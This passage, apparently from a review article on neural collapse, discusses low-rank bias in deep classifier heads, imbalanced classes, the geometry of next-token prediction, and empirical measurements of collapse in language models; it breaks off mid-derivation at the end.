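At these depths, collapse to a simplex still maximizes the angle between classes, but it doesn't maximize the margin. In the four-class example with L = 3 and matrices of norm 1, the logit vectors of the tetrahedron are 109.5 degrees apart, while neighbors in the square are 90 degrees apart. But the square is larger, so its neighbors are 0.25 apart, compared with 0.157 for the tetrahedron.

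A large norm cannot always make up for narrow angles. The next table compares three arrangements of ten classes, again with every matrix at norm 1. It gives each arrangement's smallest margin as a multiple of the simplex's.

| L | Simplex (rank 9) | Five opposite pairs (rank 5) | Regular decagon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.7 | 150 |

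At L = 3, the decagon has nearly ten times the norm of the simplex but a smaller margin, because its neighboring classes are only 36 degrees apart. An intermediate rank does better at that depth.

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discrimination and confidence. A low-rank network can have a lower training loss than a collapsed one because its logits are larger, which makes its probabilities more extreme. When both networks' logits are rescaled to the same size, the low-rank network has smaller margins. They suspect that low-rank networks generalize worse.

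### Depth without weight decay

Garrod and colleagues prove that depth alone is enough to produce the low-rank bias, which the first two papers on it attributed to weight decay. The margin problem is the same as in the one-layer case, except that it uses the total squared norm of all L + 1 matrices. That total has the same lower bound in terms of singular values as before, so the comparison between the simplex and the opposite pairs has the same result. When d ≥ K, collapse is not the global optimum if L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or if L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4.

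Collapse is still a local optimum, so the deep problem has several kinds of local optimum. In the ordinary model, by contrast, every stationary point other than collapse is a saddle.

We can see why by repeating, with weight decay, the step that led away from the square in the ordinary model. In that model, moving W and H by a small amount ε into an unused direction changed the logits by about ε², which reduced the loss by more than the penalties rose. In a deep linear head, the logits change only if all L + 1 matrices move into the new direction, and then only by about ε^(L+1), while the penalties still rise by about ε². For L > 1 and small ε, the step therefore increases the objective, and the network stays at the lower rank. The same calculation shows that weight decay turns the point where all matrices are zero from a saddle into a local minimum.

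A small change also cannot turn a collapsed solution into a lower-rank one, because at least one singular value would have to shrink all the way to zero. Garrod and Keating show that when weight decay is weak enough, some collapsed solutions are stationary points of the objective with no direction of downward curvature. Descent can settle at such a point even though better solutions exist elsewhere.

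### Softmax codes

The low-rank alternatives resemble geometries already known from narrow networks. A simplex with K classes needs K−1 dimensions, so when the features have fewer, a network must arrange its classes differently. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues worked out which arrangements have the largest margin and called them softmax codes. In two dimensions, the softmax code for K classes is a regular polygon with K corners.

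Garrod and colleagues prove that an infinitely deep linear head favors the same polygon, even if its layers are wide enough for a simplex. For large L, the cost of a logit matrix, divided by L + 1, is approximately

rank(Z) + (2/(L+1)) Σ_i ln σ_i.

The first term dominates, so the best solution has rank two. The second term then favors the smallest product of the two singular values that still gives every class a margin of 1. For vectors of equal length, the closest classes determine how long the vectors must be. Spacing the classes evenly maximizes the smallest gap, and the proof shows that this also minimizes the product.

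The theorem compares only solutions in which examples of the same class have identical logits, the class vectors are equally long, and the logit matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that the logits are inner products among a single set of K vectors. Other solutions could in principle do better. The theorem also does not cover finite depth, and the ten-class table shows that the decagon does worse at L = 3.

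For finite depths, the evidence comes from simulations. Garrod and colleagues trained deep UFMs with L = 10 and several values of K, the number of classes. In the runs that ended at rank two, the angles between neighboring classes were close to 360/K degrees. With L = 4, runs ended at various ranks r, and their normalized margins closely matched those of a one-layer model with only r feature dimensions. This suggests that depth selects softmax codes of higher rank too. To speed up convergence, Garrod and colleagues used slight weight decay for the first 200,000 epochs of these runs and none for the last 100,000, so the simulations only partly test the unregularized theory.

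### Larger singular values grow faster

With several local optima, the outcome depends on the path of training. Garrod and colleagues study this path with the Hadamard starts from their one-layer work, for which the singular vectors stay fixed. Let a_1, …, a_(K−1) be the singular values of the logit matrix in rescaled units. While they are small, they follow

da_i/dt = a_i^(2L/(L+1)) (1 − a_i).

The exponent arises because each a_i is a product of L + 1 equal factors, one from each matrix. The gradient for any one factor contains the product of the other L, so a direction that is weak in every matrix receives a very small gradient.

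Dividing by a_i gives the relative growth rate, a_i^((L−1)/(L+1)) (1 − a_i). For L = 1 the exponent is zero, which gives the equalizing effect of the one-layer case. For L > 1 and small a_i, larger values grow proportionally faster. In the one-layer example with starting values of 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio of the larger to the smaller fell slightly, but with L = 3 it rises from 2 to about 3.5 by the time the larger value reaches 0.095.

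Small deviations from collapse continue to grow until the sum of the a_i exceeds

(K−1)(L−1)/(L+1).

Above this threshold they shrink, so collapse becomes stable. The threshold is zero for L = 1 and rises with depth. At the threshold, a collapsed network has a margin of K(L−1)/(L+1) between the correct logit and each of the others. For 16 classes and L = 3, the margin is 8, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.5%. Collapse is therefore unstable for nearly all the time such a network is learning to classify its training data with confidence.

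By then, another arrangement may have taken over. When L > 1, opposite pairs also become stable at large norms. Suppose the K/2 singular values that the opposite pairs use start at γ and the others start at δ. If γ/δ exceeds (K/(K−2))^((L+1)/(L−1)), the ratio keeps growing and the network ends in opposite pairs. For K = 16 and L = 2, a ratio of 1.5 is enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that fell throughout training in the one-layer case grows without limit in this case.

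The Hadamard framework shows that such paths exist, but it does not cover every low-rank outcome. Garrod and colleagues prove that the lowest rank it allows for correct classification is log₂ K, which is 4 for 16 classes and so rules out the polygon. They also simulated training from small random initializations without this restriction. Again, the larger singular values grew early, and training then converged to a low-rank solution.

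### Why collapse is still common

The random start is one likely reason researchers find collapse so often, even if deep heads favor low rank. Garrod and colleagues prove that in deep heads, as in the one-layer model, very wide layers and very small Gaussian starting weights make the logits move toward the simplex pattern at first, so the useful singular values begin to grow almost equally.

The later amplification acts on the differences between singular values, so it has little effect if they are nearly equal. A wide network can therefore stay close to collapse through the unstable phase and then reach the phase where collapse is stable. But the theorem covers only the first instant of training. Garrod and colleagues argue informally that the alignment lasts long enough to determine the outcome. In their simulations with L = 3 and ten classes, wider networks ended at higher ranks.

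Garrod and Keating offer another explanation, based on counting solutions. The directions a hidden layer uses can rotate without changing the logits if the neighboring matrices rotate to match. A solution that uses more directions has more such rotations. For each arrangement, they compute the dimension of the set of weights and features that produce the same logits. As the width grows, the dimension for collapse divided by the dimension for an arrangement of rank r rises toward (K−1)/r. For ten classes in five opposite pairs (K = 10, r = 5), the limit is 1.8.

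This explanation is weaker than it may seem, because training does not necessarily reach a larger set of solutions more often. Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic and note that low-rank solutions still occur when the set of collapsed solutions has the larger dimension. They also show that as weight decay vanishes, collapse and opposite pairs both become flat minima and the ratio of their curvatures stays fixed, so flatness alone does not seem to explain the preference for collapse.

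Weaker weight decay also brings the loss of the collapsed solution closer to the lowest possible loss, so lowering the rank reduces the loss by less. In simulations with L = 2 and ten classes, Garrod and Keating found collapse more often with wider layers and weaker weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues saw the same trends in the ReLU model, and also found lower ranks at higher learning rates. Their wider networks ended with a higher training loss on average, because they collapsed more often and collapsed solutions have a higher loss than low-rank ones.

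### Tests with ResNet-20

All three studies of the low-rank bias also included experiments on a ResNet-20 with a fully connected head, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Súkeník and colleagues first penalized only the ResNet's output and the head's matrices, as the theory does. With a four-layer head on CIFAR-10, the class means in the intermediate layers had rank 5 or 6 instead of 10, and the total loss was lower than that of any collapsed solution. Gradient descent even found the arrangement in which each class corresponds to a pair of coordinates.

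The effect was smaller when weight decay was applied to the whole network in the ordinary way. The third layer of a five-layer head had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. The features within each class collapsed in every layer. Súkeník and colleagues used very strong weight decay for these runs, 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST. These are 160 and 80 times the value that Papyan and colleagues used for both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell only with strong weight decay. Garrod and Keating also found low-rank logits instead of a simplex on CIFAR-10, with cross-entropy and a weight decay of 0.01.

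Garrod and colleagues trained ReLU heads with one to eight layers, each 50 units wide, without weight decay. They measured the effective rank, which equals r when a matrix has r equal singular values and counts weaker ones only in part. With one layer, the effective rank was close to 9, the rank of a simplex with ten classes. It fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose when they widened a three-layer head from 50 to 200 units. These trends match the linear theory even though the heads contained ReLUs, so they support the claim that depth lowers rank even without weight decay.

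Among 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to perform worse on the test set. This fits the idea that low-rank networks trade margin for confidence. But the networks also differed in depth and width, which can affect test performance in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip (residual) connections may help explain why Papyan and colleagues did not see low-rank alternatives. Most of the networks Papyan and colleagues surveyed had them, and the VGG networks, which lack them, showed the weakest collapse. The idea is plausible because a skip connection carries every direction forward without using any weights, so keeping many directions adds little to the loss. It would also fit the theorem that collapse becomes optimal in very deep ResNets and transformers.

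The number of layers in the head may be a simpler explanation. An ordinary ResNet has only one linear layer after its last residual block, which corresponds to L = 1. For L = 1, the theory predicts collapse whether or not the earlier layers have skip connections. Training a deep head with and without skip connections on top of the same ResNet would help distinguish the two explanations.

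## What does the theory predict for next-token prediction?

Language models are classifiers too. Their input is a context, meaning the text so far, and they predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in the vocabulary acts as a class, with its own row in the classifier W. But language violates the conditions under which the theory predicts a simplex. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four of them:

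- Few classes. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, so a simplex would need almost 50,000 feature dimensions. The widest models that Wu and Papyan trained themselves had 1,024 dimensions for 29,233 tokens.
- Equal classes. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a token occurs 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
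- One certain label per input. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases.
- Many passes over the data. Most language models see their training text for a few epochs at most and stop long before the terminal phase.

The unconstrained features model still makes predictions when one condition fails and the others hold. If there are too many classes, but they are equal in size and every label is certain, the best arrangement is a softmax code, described in the previous section. Unequal classes and uncertain labels lead to other geometries.

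### Rare classes can merge

In the unconstrained features model, classes of unequal size still satisfy NC1, but their means no longer form a simplex. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues point out in *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) that Zhu and colleagues' landscape theorem also still holds if the features have enough dimensions.

Fang and colleagues studied datasets with some large classes of n_A examples each and some small classes of n_B examples each. They solved their layer-peeled model numerically for ten classes while increasing the imbalance ratio R = n_A/n_B. The classifier rows of the small classes moved closer together and became identical at a finite value of R, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability on every input, so it cannot tell them apart even on its training data. They proved only that the rows converge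 as R tends to infinity.

For the penalized objective, the criterion for a global minimum by Zhu and colleagues also gives a finite threshold. Suppose the small classes share one classifier row. Pulling their logits slightly apart lowers the average loss at a rate of √n_B/N and raises the penalty at a rate of √(λ_W λ_H), both per unit of nuclear norm. The small classes therefore stay merged if

√n_B / N ≤ √(λ_W λ_H).

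With two large classes of 1,000 examples each, two small classes, and both penalties set to 0.001, the small classes merge if they have four examples each but not if they have five. They merge when they contribute so little to the average loss that separating them would reduce it by less than the larger weights would increase the penalties.

Fang and colleagues then trained VGG and ResNet networks on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, and found that the rows of the small classes did merge once R was large enough. For a VGG13 with seven large and three small classes, the model predicted the ratio at which this happened quite accurately, at two strengths of weight decay. When they kept the small classes at five or six examples and added data only to the large ones, the networks did worse on test images from the small classes at R = 1,000.

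### The SELI geometry

Minority collapse occurs only when the penalties are strong enough relative to the size of the small classes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues studied the case where the penalties vanish and the network fits every training example. They proved that when classes come in two sizes and d ≥ K−1, the logits with the largest margin are the same as for equal classes. Up to scale, the correct class has logit 1 − 1/K and every other class has −1/K. The imbalance changes only how these logits factor into W and H. They call the result simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI.

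A small example shows how the split changes. Take two large classes with ten examples each and two small classes with one example each. The logit matrix has three singular directions:

- One separates the two large classes from each other, with singular value √10 ≈ 3.16.
- One separates the large pair from the small pair, with singular value √5.5 ≈ 2.35.
- One separates the two small classes from each other, with singular value 1.

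The W with the lowest penalty weights each direction in proportion to the square root of its singular value, so it separates the large classes more strongly than the small ones. The features of the small classes are longer and farther apart, which compensates for the weaker separation in W.

| Cosine | Large classes | Small classes | Four equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two classifier rows | −0.46 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
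| Between the features of two classes | −0.19 | −0.65 | −0.33 |
| Between a class's row and its features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1 |

NC2 fails for both the classifier and the features, and NC3 holds only approximately. As the imbalance R grows, the classifier rows of the small classes slowly converge. The cosine between them is 0.56 at R = 100 and 0.84 at R = 1,000, and it reaches 1 only in the limit.

The angles depend on the strength of the penalties, unlike with equal classes, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that no positive penalty gives exactly the SELI geometry if there are more than two classes. In their experiments, ResNet-18 networks trained on unbalanced CIFAR10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST came closer to SELI than to a simplex. But convergence got worse as the imbalance increased, and was consistently worse for the features than for the classifier. Their theorem also assumes that class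 frequencies take only two values, while token frequencies in language vary continuously.

### When several tokens can come next

The same context can precede different tokens. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) therefore group the training data into distinct contexts and label each with a vector of next-token frequencies. Most entries are zero, because only a few tokens follow a given context. The loss can no longer reach zero. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that remains even if the network predicts every frequency correctly.

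They then treat the features of each distinct context as free variables and let the penalty go to zero. If d is at least the vocabulary size V, the logits split into two parts:

- A finite part gives the observed tokens the right relative probabilities. If milk follows a context 80% of the time and tea 20%, the logit of milk exceeds that of tea by ln 4 ≈ 1.39.
- A growing part separates the tokens that ever follow the context from those that never do. It treats all the observed tokens alike, whatever their frequencies.

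The growing part of the logits eventually dominates, so the directions of the features depend only on which tokens can follow each context. This part points in the direction of a particular logit matrix. For each context, that matrix gives equal logits to the observed tokens and logits at least 1 lower to the rest, and it has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices that do so. Finding it takes a lot of computation for large datasets. Zhao and colleagues propose a simple substitute: a matrix with a one for each token that can follow a context and a zero for the others, with each column's average then subtracted.

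For example, suppose that milk or tea can follow "She drank the" and "He poured the", only fence follows "She painted the", and only door follows "He slammed the". The centered matrix is:

| Next token | She drank the | He poured the | She painted the | He slammed the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | ½ | ½ | −¼ | −¼ |
| tea | ½ | ½ | −¼ | −¼ |
| fence | −½ | −½ | ¾ | −¼ |
| door | −½ | −½ | −¼ | ¾ |

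This matrix meets a condition in the paper that guarantees it is the exact solution. Its singular vectors and singular values give the limiting geometry. The features of the two drink contexts point in the same direction, even if milk is much more common after one than after the other. Their cosine with the features of "She painted the" is −0.49, and the cosine between "She painted the" and "He slammed the" is −0.52. The classifier rows for milk and tea also converge to the same direction, because the two words follow the same contexts.

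Contexts that share only some of their next tokens align partially. Zhao and colleagues solve the fully symmetric case, in which every possible set of k next tokens occurs once. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and k = 3, the cosine between two contexts is 0.52 if they share two next tokens, 0.05 if they share one and −0.43 if they share none. With k = 1, each context has only one possible next token, and the result is the ordinary simplex.

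They tested the predictions on small transformers. They trained one, with four layers and 128 feature dimensions, on about 400 distinct contexts from TinyStories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The angles between its features closely resembled the predicted ones. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had aligned features, and verbs tended to cluster with verbs. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 full stories also matched the centered matrix well, although computing the exact prediction for it required too much computation.

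These tests meet the theory's assumptions much better than practical language models do. The vocabularies were smaller than the feature dimension, and training continued until the loss had almost reached its minimum. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current language models are not trained that close to the minimum. They also use the limit of vanishing penalties in place of long training without penalties, a substitution nobody has justified for this nonconvex problem.

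### Singular directions as concepts

The singular directions of the centered matrix can have meanings. The example above has two such directions. The one with the larger singular value, 1.58, separates drinks from the other two nouns, and the one with singular value 1 separates fence from door. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, call such directions concepts. They illustrate them with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", where the direction with the largest singular value separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other animals.

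Combinations of directions often correspond to something a person would name, though many single directions don't. Zhao and Thrampoulidis group words and contexts by their signs on several of the largest directions. In the organism data, one sign picks out animals, adding a second narrows the group to mammals, and adding a third narrows it to felines.

They also find that the network learns the larger directions first. They support this with the squared-error version of the model, which behaves like a two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues had already solved exactly. Early in training, from a small random start, a direction with singular value σ grows like exp(σt). The drinks direction in the example therefore grows 1.58 times as fast as the one that separates fence from door, and the network learns broad categories before fine ones. Language models use cross-entropy, for which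 this argument is only suggestive.

### Unique contexts should erase meaning

In these results, similar contexts align because they share next tokens. Long contexts rarely share any, because a passage of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in the training data. Each such context appears with a single next token, so its label is effectively certain. If "She drank the" occurred only once, before milk, and "He poured the" only once, before tea, the four contexts in the example would belong to four different classes. The theory would then place them at the corners of a tetrahedron, with the two drink contexts as far from each other as from "He slammed the".

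Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) raise a puzzle in *Structure Before Collapse*. Language models clearly represent similarities between contexts. For instance, they represent that the next word after "Mary broke the" is probably a rigid, inanimate object. Yet for most of their training examples, the theory predicts features that depend only on the next token. Unequal token frequencies don't resolve the puzzle, since the SELI geometry also depends only on the labels.

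### Three synthetic languages

To see what happens in practice, Zhao and colleagues built three artificial languages in which every context is unique but contexts share hidden categories.

In the simplest language, an input is a unique ID number, a color and a shape, as in "768 DARK_RED SMALL_CIRCLE". The label combines the general color and shape, here RED_CIRCLE. There are two colors and four shapes. The general categories never appear in the input, and the labels RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE are no more related than any other two labels.

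The second language has simple sentences with determiners, adjectives, a subject, a verb and a final object. The ten kinds of subject and ten kinds of verb together determine which of 100 kinds of object appears. Some kinds of verb are much more common than others, as in natural language, so the classes are unequally frequent and the comparison is with SELI instead of a simplex.

In the third language, parentheses mark nested phrases. The last token has to match the category of an earlier token, and the tree structure of the phrase, rather than a fixed position, determines which one. This imitates how grammar determines, for example, which part of a sentence a negation applies to.

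| | Colors and shapes | Simple sentences | Nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 800 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Classes | 8 | 100 | 16 |
| Transformer layers | 1 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 8 |
| Feature dimensions | 4 to 64 | 32 to 256 | 8 to 256 |

They trained each transformer for 10,000 epochs and computed the loss only on the last token, so that every label was certain. At intervals they took the inner products between the last-layer features of all training examples and correlated them with two patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two examples is the number of hidden categories they share, while in the collapsed pattern it depends only on their labels.

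In all three languages, the semantic pattern appeared before the collapsed one. In the color and shape language it was already clear at epoch 30, and the correlation with it came close to 1 for some models. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the collapsed pattern kept rising. Larger models showed both phases more strongly, and the widest had 64 dimensions for eight classes, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the semantic phase.

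The two patterns overlap, which makes the raw correlations harder to interpret. Examples with the same label also share all their categories, so in the color and shape language a perfectly collapsed network would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic pattern. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of examples with different labels, and the semantic structure again strengthened early and weakened later.

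Collapse was less complete in the other two languages. After 10,000 epochs on the simple sentences, the features still had some structure that the labels do not explain, which the paper tentatively attributes to the unequal classes. In the nested language, the semantic groups were still faintly visible at the end, most clearly in models with 8 or 16 dimensions, though 8 dimensions are too few for a simplex of 16 classes. The collapsed pattern was generally strongest in layers near the output, while earlier layers could keep semantic structure for longer.

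The early phase resembles the temporary clusters that Yang and colleagues saw when they trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes. Their final features still contained traces of the original classes, and the new experiments suggest that these traces may be left over from such a phase. The experiments don't prove that longer training would always remove the traces.

### A model that depends on the inputs

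The unconstrained features model cannot reproduce the semantic phase because it has no inputs. Zhao and colleagues propose a slightly richer model in which each token has its own trainable vector. The features of a context are the sum of its tokens' vectors, rescaled to length one, and a classifier W turns them into logits. The model is a "bag of words" because it ignores word order, and the rescaling places all features on a sphere. On the color and shape language, this spherical bag-of-words model goes through the same two phases as the transformers.

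The first of two theorems about the model concerns a single gradient step. It fixes W as a simplex and assumes that the initial predictions are nearly uniform, that the unscaled features have about the same length, and that they are barely aligned with the correct classifier rows. With m contexts per class, the step changes the unscaled features of every context in class k by approximately a multiple of

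w_k + m Σ_j s_kj w_j,

where s_kj is the number of attributes that classes k and j share. The first term comes from the ID, which affects only its own context. The sum comes from the color and shape tokens. Every context that contains the token for red pulls that token's vector toward its own class, and this moves all the other red contexts too.

In one of the paper's simulations, m is 5. The step then moves the red circles by 11 times their own classifier row plus 5 times the row of each class with which they share a color or shape. From this we can work out the cosines between the changes for different classes:

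| Compared with red circles | After one step | At the simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Blue circles | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Blue squares | −0.70 | −0.14 |

Color has a larger effect than shape because four classes share each color and only two share each shape. If the features start small, these changes soon outweigh their initial values, so the semantic pattern appears even though the labels contain no information about which classes are similar.

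By the second theorem, if gradient descent converges to a global minimum, the rescaled features form an exact simplex. The proof relies on each context having an ID, a token that occurs nowhere else. Changing the ID's vector can give the context any features, whatever the shared tokens contribute. At the minimum, each context therefore has the features that are best for its own label, as in the unconstrained features model.

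This result depends on the rescaling. Without it, the loss has no minimum, and the features can grow forever. Gradient descent then tends to find the smallest weights for a given margin, and shared tokens help keep the weights small because a single vector for red serves every red context. Zhao and colleagues report that the semantic structure remains at convergence without the rescaling. With the rescaling, the features lie on a sphere, so they cannot reduce the loss by growing, and only the exact direction of the correct classifier row gives the lowest loss. The rescaling plays the role of the normalization layer at the end of a transformer.

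The theorems cover the first step of training and the final state, but not what happens in between. The theorem about the final state assumes that training reaches a global minimum. In simulations, the semantic phase appeared whether W was fixed or trainable, although a trainable W delayed the collapse.

### Training on fresh text

These results reconcile neural collapse with semantic structure only when training repeats the same examples many times. Language models usually see most of their text about once, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens in that case. In their spherical model, the simplex depends on the vectors for the IDs, and each ID occurs in only one example. In a single pass, each ID's vector would receive one update, while the vector for red would receive hundreds. This suggests that the semantic pattern would still be in place when training ends, but nobody has tested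 this on the synthetic languages.

A language model also learns to predict the first few tokens of a passage, and many different tokens can follow a context of three words. The 2024 theory of shared next tokens applies to these predictions. These short-context predictions make up a tiny fraction of the training signal in long passages, but they might still give the network its first semantic structure, which longer contexts could then build on. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest experiments that vary how often contexts repeat.

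## Do trained language models collapse?

Ordinary language models violate several conditions of the collapse theorems, so only measurements can show how close they come to neural collapse. Measurements so far show some movement toward it during training, but contexts with the same next token still have very different features, even in models with billions of parameters.

### Measuring collapse with tokens as classes

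Wu and Papyan carried out the first systematic test. They trained 230 transformers on TinyStories for up to 10 epochs, with 1 to 12 layers, 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. Each of the 470 million positions in the training text belongs to the class of the token that actually comes next, and μ_c is the average feature vector over all positions in class c. They adapted the four properties as follows:

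- NC1: for each pair of classes, the average of their two within-class variances, divided by the fourth power of the distance between their means. The more usual ratio divides by the square of the distance.
- NC2: how much the lengths of the centered means vary, and how much the cosines between them vary. Since there are too many classes for a simplex, they also measured how evenly the means spread over a sphere ("hyperspherical uniformity").
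- NC3: the cosine between each classifier row and its class mean. They also measured how much this cosine varies across classes, and call low variation "uniform duality".
- NC4: how often the model's prediction on validation text matches the class with the nearest mean.

Larger models and longer training lowered the NC1 measure, and width mattered more than depth. The class means also spread more evenly over the sphere, and predictions matched the nearest mean more often. Stronger weight decay (0.1 instead of 0.0005) strengthened these trends. However, the classifier rows did not align better with the class means as the models grew, and the cosines between class means seemed to become less equal.

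This last result may be an artifact of how Wu and Papyan measure variation. They divide the standard deviation of the cosines by their average, which fell to about 0.001 in larger models. Centering keeps that average close to zero whatever the network has learned, so the ratio can rise even if the cosines become more equal.

A related problem is that the NC1 measure depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature vector cuts the measure to a quarter, and the class means grew longer with width and training. Abrahao found the same flaw in his own earlier work on Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The measure had improved 145-fold with model size, but the larger feature dimension accounted for a factor of 64. With the usual ratio, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

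For the same reason, a small value does not mean that the features have collapsed. In the largest model that Wu and Papyan trained for 10 epochs, the measure averaged 0.000177. They list an average scaled length of about 107 for its class means, which are nearly perpendicular, so two means are typically about 150 apart. If the lengths and variances are in the same units, the usual ratio of within-class variance to squared distance between classes is 0.000177 × 150² ≈ 4. Collapse would bring this ratio close to zero.

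### The link to validation loss

Most of the measures improved along with validation loss, but larger models and longer training could improve both without any direct link between them. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. They shuffled the losses among the copies 10,000 times to see how often chance would give an equally strong correlation.

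| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, within-class variability | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| NC2, equal lengths | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| NC2, equal angles | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3, alignment | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| NC4, nearest mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Five of the seven correlations are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but only those for hyperspherical uniformity, alignment and the nearest-mean property remain significant after correcting for seven tests. This is some evidence for a link that does not depend on model size, but it comes from one small architecture trained for one epoch. Alignment is also inconsistent, since it correlates with loss among these copies but not across models of different sizes.

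### Could the optimizer explain the missing alignment?

Wu and Papyan do not name their optimizer, but they adapted a Hugging Face training script that uses AdamW by default. *Optimizer Choice Matters For The Emergence of Neural Collapse* reports that in its image classifiers, AdamW left the average of the classifier's rows large, which lowered the classifier's alignment with the class means. Wu and Papyan center the class means but not the classifier rows, so a large average row would also affect their measure. Some misalignment should remain even with centered rows, because in the SELI geometry for classes of unequal size, the classifier rows and class means align only approximately.

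Abrahao's models were also trained with AdamW, according to his paper, so the caution applies to his results on classifier weights too.

### Where the variance lies

For his single-author preprint, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text. He groups the next-token classes into ten broad categories by clustering their means, then splits the total variance of the features into three parts:

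- Within a token: how far the features of individual contexts lie from the mean for their next token.
- Token identity: how far the token means lie from the mean of their category.
- Between categories: how far the category means lie from the overall mean.

Each part is an average of squared distances, weighted by how often each token occurs. The three parts add up exactly to the total, and their shares do not depend on the scale of the features.

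| Model | Within a token | Token identity | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The within-token share would be zero under complete collapse. In 13 of the 14 models it is between 79% and 91%, and 4% to 12% of the variance lies between categories. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao considers degenerate because its category means lie almost on a line. Even in GPT-2 XL, the within-token share is far above the 20% maximum that Rangamani and colleagues set for calling a layer of an image classifier collapsed.

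The shares show no consistent trend with model size, although the largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. In a subset of the models, Abrahao increased the number of token types from about 500 to about 25,000, and the shares changed little. He took the features from the second-to-last layer, but the theorems concern the features that enter the classifier.

### Why uncertain next tokens prevent collapse

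Much of the within-token variance is unavoidable if the next token is uncertain. Suppose two kinds of context are equally common. Milk follows the first kind 60% of the time and tea 40%, and the odds are reversed for the second kind. A model that predicts these odds perfectly needs only two feature vectors, one for each kind of context, which we can place at +1 and −1 on a line.

Both papers group the contexts by the token that actually came next. Of the contexts followed by "milk", 60% are at +1 and 40% at −1, so their mean is 0.2 and their variance is 0.96. The total variance is 1, so 96% of it lies within the groups, even though all contexts of the same kind have identical features. If the split were 90% and 10%, the within-group share would be 36%.

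Grouping contexts by the observed token therefore does not test the previous section's theory of shared next tokens. A test would have to group contexts by their possible next tokens, which neither paper does.

### The information floor

Abrahao argues for a lower limit on a different quantity, the spread of features within a whole category. For a category of two tokens, a and b, let u be the difference between their classifier rows. Given that the next token is a or b, the model's probability for a is a logistic function of ⟨u, h⟩, up to a constant. If this probability changes with context, the features h must change too, because the classifier is the same for every context.

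The result makes this quantitative. Let q̄ be the average probability of a within the category, and R an upper bound on the length of u. Let I be the information that context provides about the choice, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities in a given context and their average. Then

spread within the category ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

The proof first uses a standard inequality to show that the variance of the probability is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the variance of ⟨u, h⟩ must be at least 16 times the variance of the probability. Finally, if the features have a spread of D, the variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at most R²D.

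If the model gives a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, I is 0.368 and the lower bound on the spread is 1.47/R². These probabilities actually require a spread of at least 4.83/R², so the bound is valid but loose.

Abrahao proves the lower bound only for categories of two tokens. For larger categories it is a conjecture, and he expects the bound to weaken as the number of tokens grows. With around 500 tokens, it would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker, too weak to be useful as a quantitative limit.

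The floor also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It prevents a category from collapsing to a single point, but each token's contexts could still collapse to one. Similarly, an image classifier that maps all cats to one point and all dogs to another has completely collapsed, even though the category of animals still has a spread. Ruling out collapse for each token's contexts requires the argument from uncertain next tokens. The floor also shrinks as the classifier rows grow longer, and it bounds the absolute spread from below, while NC1 concerns the spread relative to the distances between classes.

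### How weight decay treats categories

The same preprint derives a prediction for the geometry between categories. Write each classifier row as the average row of its category plus a remainder. The remainders sum to zero within each category, so the squared penalty splits exactly:

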